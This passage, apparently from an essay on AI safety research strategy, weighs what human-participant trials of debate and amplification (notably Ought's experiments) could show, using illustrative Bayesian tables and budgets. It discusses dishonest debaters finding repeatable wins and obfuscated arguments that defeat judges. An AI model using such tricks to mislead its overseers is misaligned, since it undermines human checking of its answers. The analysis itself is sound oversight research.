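A small amplification trial will probably fail whether or not the scheme could work at full size. A success would be much stronger evidence than a failure. For debate, the most informative result is finding a method that lets a dishonest expert win repeatedly. The table applies Bayes' rule to invented but plausible probabilities, starting from a 50% belief that the scheme can work.

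| Result | Chance if the scheme can work | Chance if it can't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small amplification trial fails | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Small amplification trial succeeds | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Players find a repeatable dishonest win | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Players look for one and find none | 95% | 50% | 66% |

The failed trial barely changes anyone's mind. Repeating it doesn't help much either if every trial is too small for the same reason.

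A repeatable dishonest win is different because debate is supposed to give the honest side a good reply to *every* argument, so one argument with no good reply is a counterexample. Confirming it takes few trials. If judges were normally right 90% of the time, a dishonest debater would win three debates in a row only once in a thousand. The team has to use new questions for these debates, since anyone who looks through enough old ones will find a losing streak. It should also change the honest debater and the judge, in case one of them was weak.

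Even a confirmed win for the dishonest debater is evidence against only the current rules. OpenAI's team found several such wins and changed the rules each time to prevent them. Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find, were a more serious problem because they still worked after all the rule changes.

Experimenters also need to check whether a success came from one player working alone. Wentworth reported a Relay participant's account that the notes were mostly useless until one player ignored them and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. Shah had predicted that this could happen. The account is second-hand, and on at least one puzzle the players clearly did build on each other's work. But if some player has a 6% chance of solving the task alone, whether or not the scheme works, a success raises confidence that the scheme works to only 66% instead of 83%.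 Experimenters therefore need tasks that no participant could finish within one turn.

Shah thought that Ought had looked for results that would support a safety argument if positive, rather than results that would rule out factored cognition if negative. With the probabilities in the table, such a trial succeeds 6% of the time, so the most likely outcome was a failure from which nobody could conclude much. It can still be a reasonable bet, and Ought described its donors as taking a "hits-based" approach, accepting many failures for the sake of a rare large success.

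### Does the answer arrive in time?

Researchers could test these schemes with people about four years before they could test them with models. In August 2022, Ought's staff still called models "barely capable enough" to stand in for crowd workers. The most useful result from those years was the obfuscated arguments problem, which led Barnes and Christiano to pursue other methods before anyone had trained an advanced system by debate.

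There is less evidence that early results changed what Ought built. Ought based Elicit on decomposition although its experiments hadn't shown that decomposition works. Stuhlmüller regarded Elicit as the natural continuation of the studies with people, and found that working on a real product brought research assumptions closer to actual use. So Ought's years with human participants may have given it experience in splitting up tasks, but its decision to keep doing so didn't depend on the results.

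Wentworth recalls that when he asked Christiano in 2019 what he would do if the experiments failed, Christiano said he would return to more foundational research. Christiano had done so by 2022, but it isn't clear from Wentworth's recollection how much the experiments influenced that change.

Early results also help only the people who hear about them. Ought stopped the main Relay experiment in November 2018, but a full account did not come out until July 2020. In 2022 Wentworth complained that a popular introductory course on AI safety taught decomposition without mentioning Ought's experiments.

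Wei Dai asked under Evans's announcement whether there had been more experiments and what the end of the experiments implied about whether such schemes were viable. Nobody replied there. The closest answer is the staff's admission in 2022 that they had struggled to tell whether the mechanism was bad or the task was badly chosen.

Ought's silence is some evidence that it had no impressive success, since it would have had good reason to publish one. It is much weaker evidence that decomposition fails, because an organisation whose experiments were slow and ambiguous would also have stopped publishing, and this fits what Ought's staff later described. A short final report listing the unfinished trees and the reasons for stopping would have taken a few days and spared others from guessing.

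### Three ways to spend $100,000

Suppose a funder in 2019 had $100,000 for participants, enough for 4,000 hours at $25 an hour. Staff and software would cost several times as much, as they did at Ought. The funder could pay for many shallow trials or a few deep ones, or keep the money until models could do the work. The amounts below are based on the earlier estimates of the cost of a tree.

| Use of the money | What it buys | Question it can answer | What it would miss |
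|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow trials | About 760 trees with one level of sub-questions | Does a new rule or instruction help judges choose correctly at one step? | Errors that build up over several levels |
| Deep trials | 20 full trees with three levels | Where do deep trees go wrong, and does the same dishonest trick keep working? | A precise success rate |
| Waiting for models | 1,000 trees with three levels, on new questions, and 7,200 human judgements | How often does the scheme work with these particular models? | Anything developers need to know before the models exist |

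With the shallow trials, the funder could compare two sets of rules on 380 trees each and would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79%. These trials are the best choice for improving instructions or screening judges.

The 20 deep trees would take Ought's contractors about six months. Deep trials are fairly good for finding faults but poor for measuring accuracy. If judges were right 75% of the time, 20 trials would have only a 62% chance of showing that the judges beat guessing. But a trick that turns up in one tree out of ten would have an 88% chance of appearing at least once, and the experimenters could then test it on purpose.

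The budget for waiting assumes that each new question with a trusted answer costs $50. A thousand questions would use half of the money, and fees for running the models would take another $23,000. The remaining $27,000 would pay for 1,080 hours of human judging, at nine minutes per judgement. Waiting would produce by far the most data, but in 2019 the funder couldn't have known whether the wait would be three years or fifteen.

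A mixture would have suited 2019 better than any of the three alone:

- $20,000 for four skilled players to spend 200 hours each looking for ways to win dishonestly.
- $26,000 for 200 one-level trees, enough to tell 60% accuracy from guessing or to check a trick on new questions.
- $24,000 for five deep trees, to see whether anything breaks that one level did not reveal.
- $30,000 kept for models.

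The one-level test comes first so that, if the skilled players find a trick that beats every judge, the funder can postpone the deep trees until somebody has repaired the rules. If they find nothing, the funder has a better reason to pay for deep trees, although a trick could still exist that four people missed in 800 hours. The plan doesn't include a demonstration that amplification solves problems no individual could, because $100,000 in wages can't pay for a tree anywhere near large enough.
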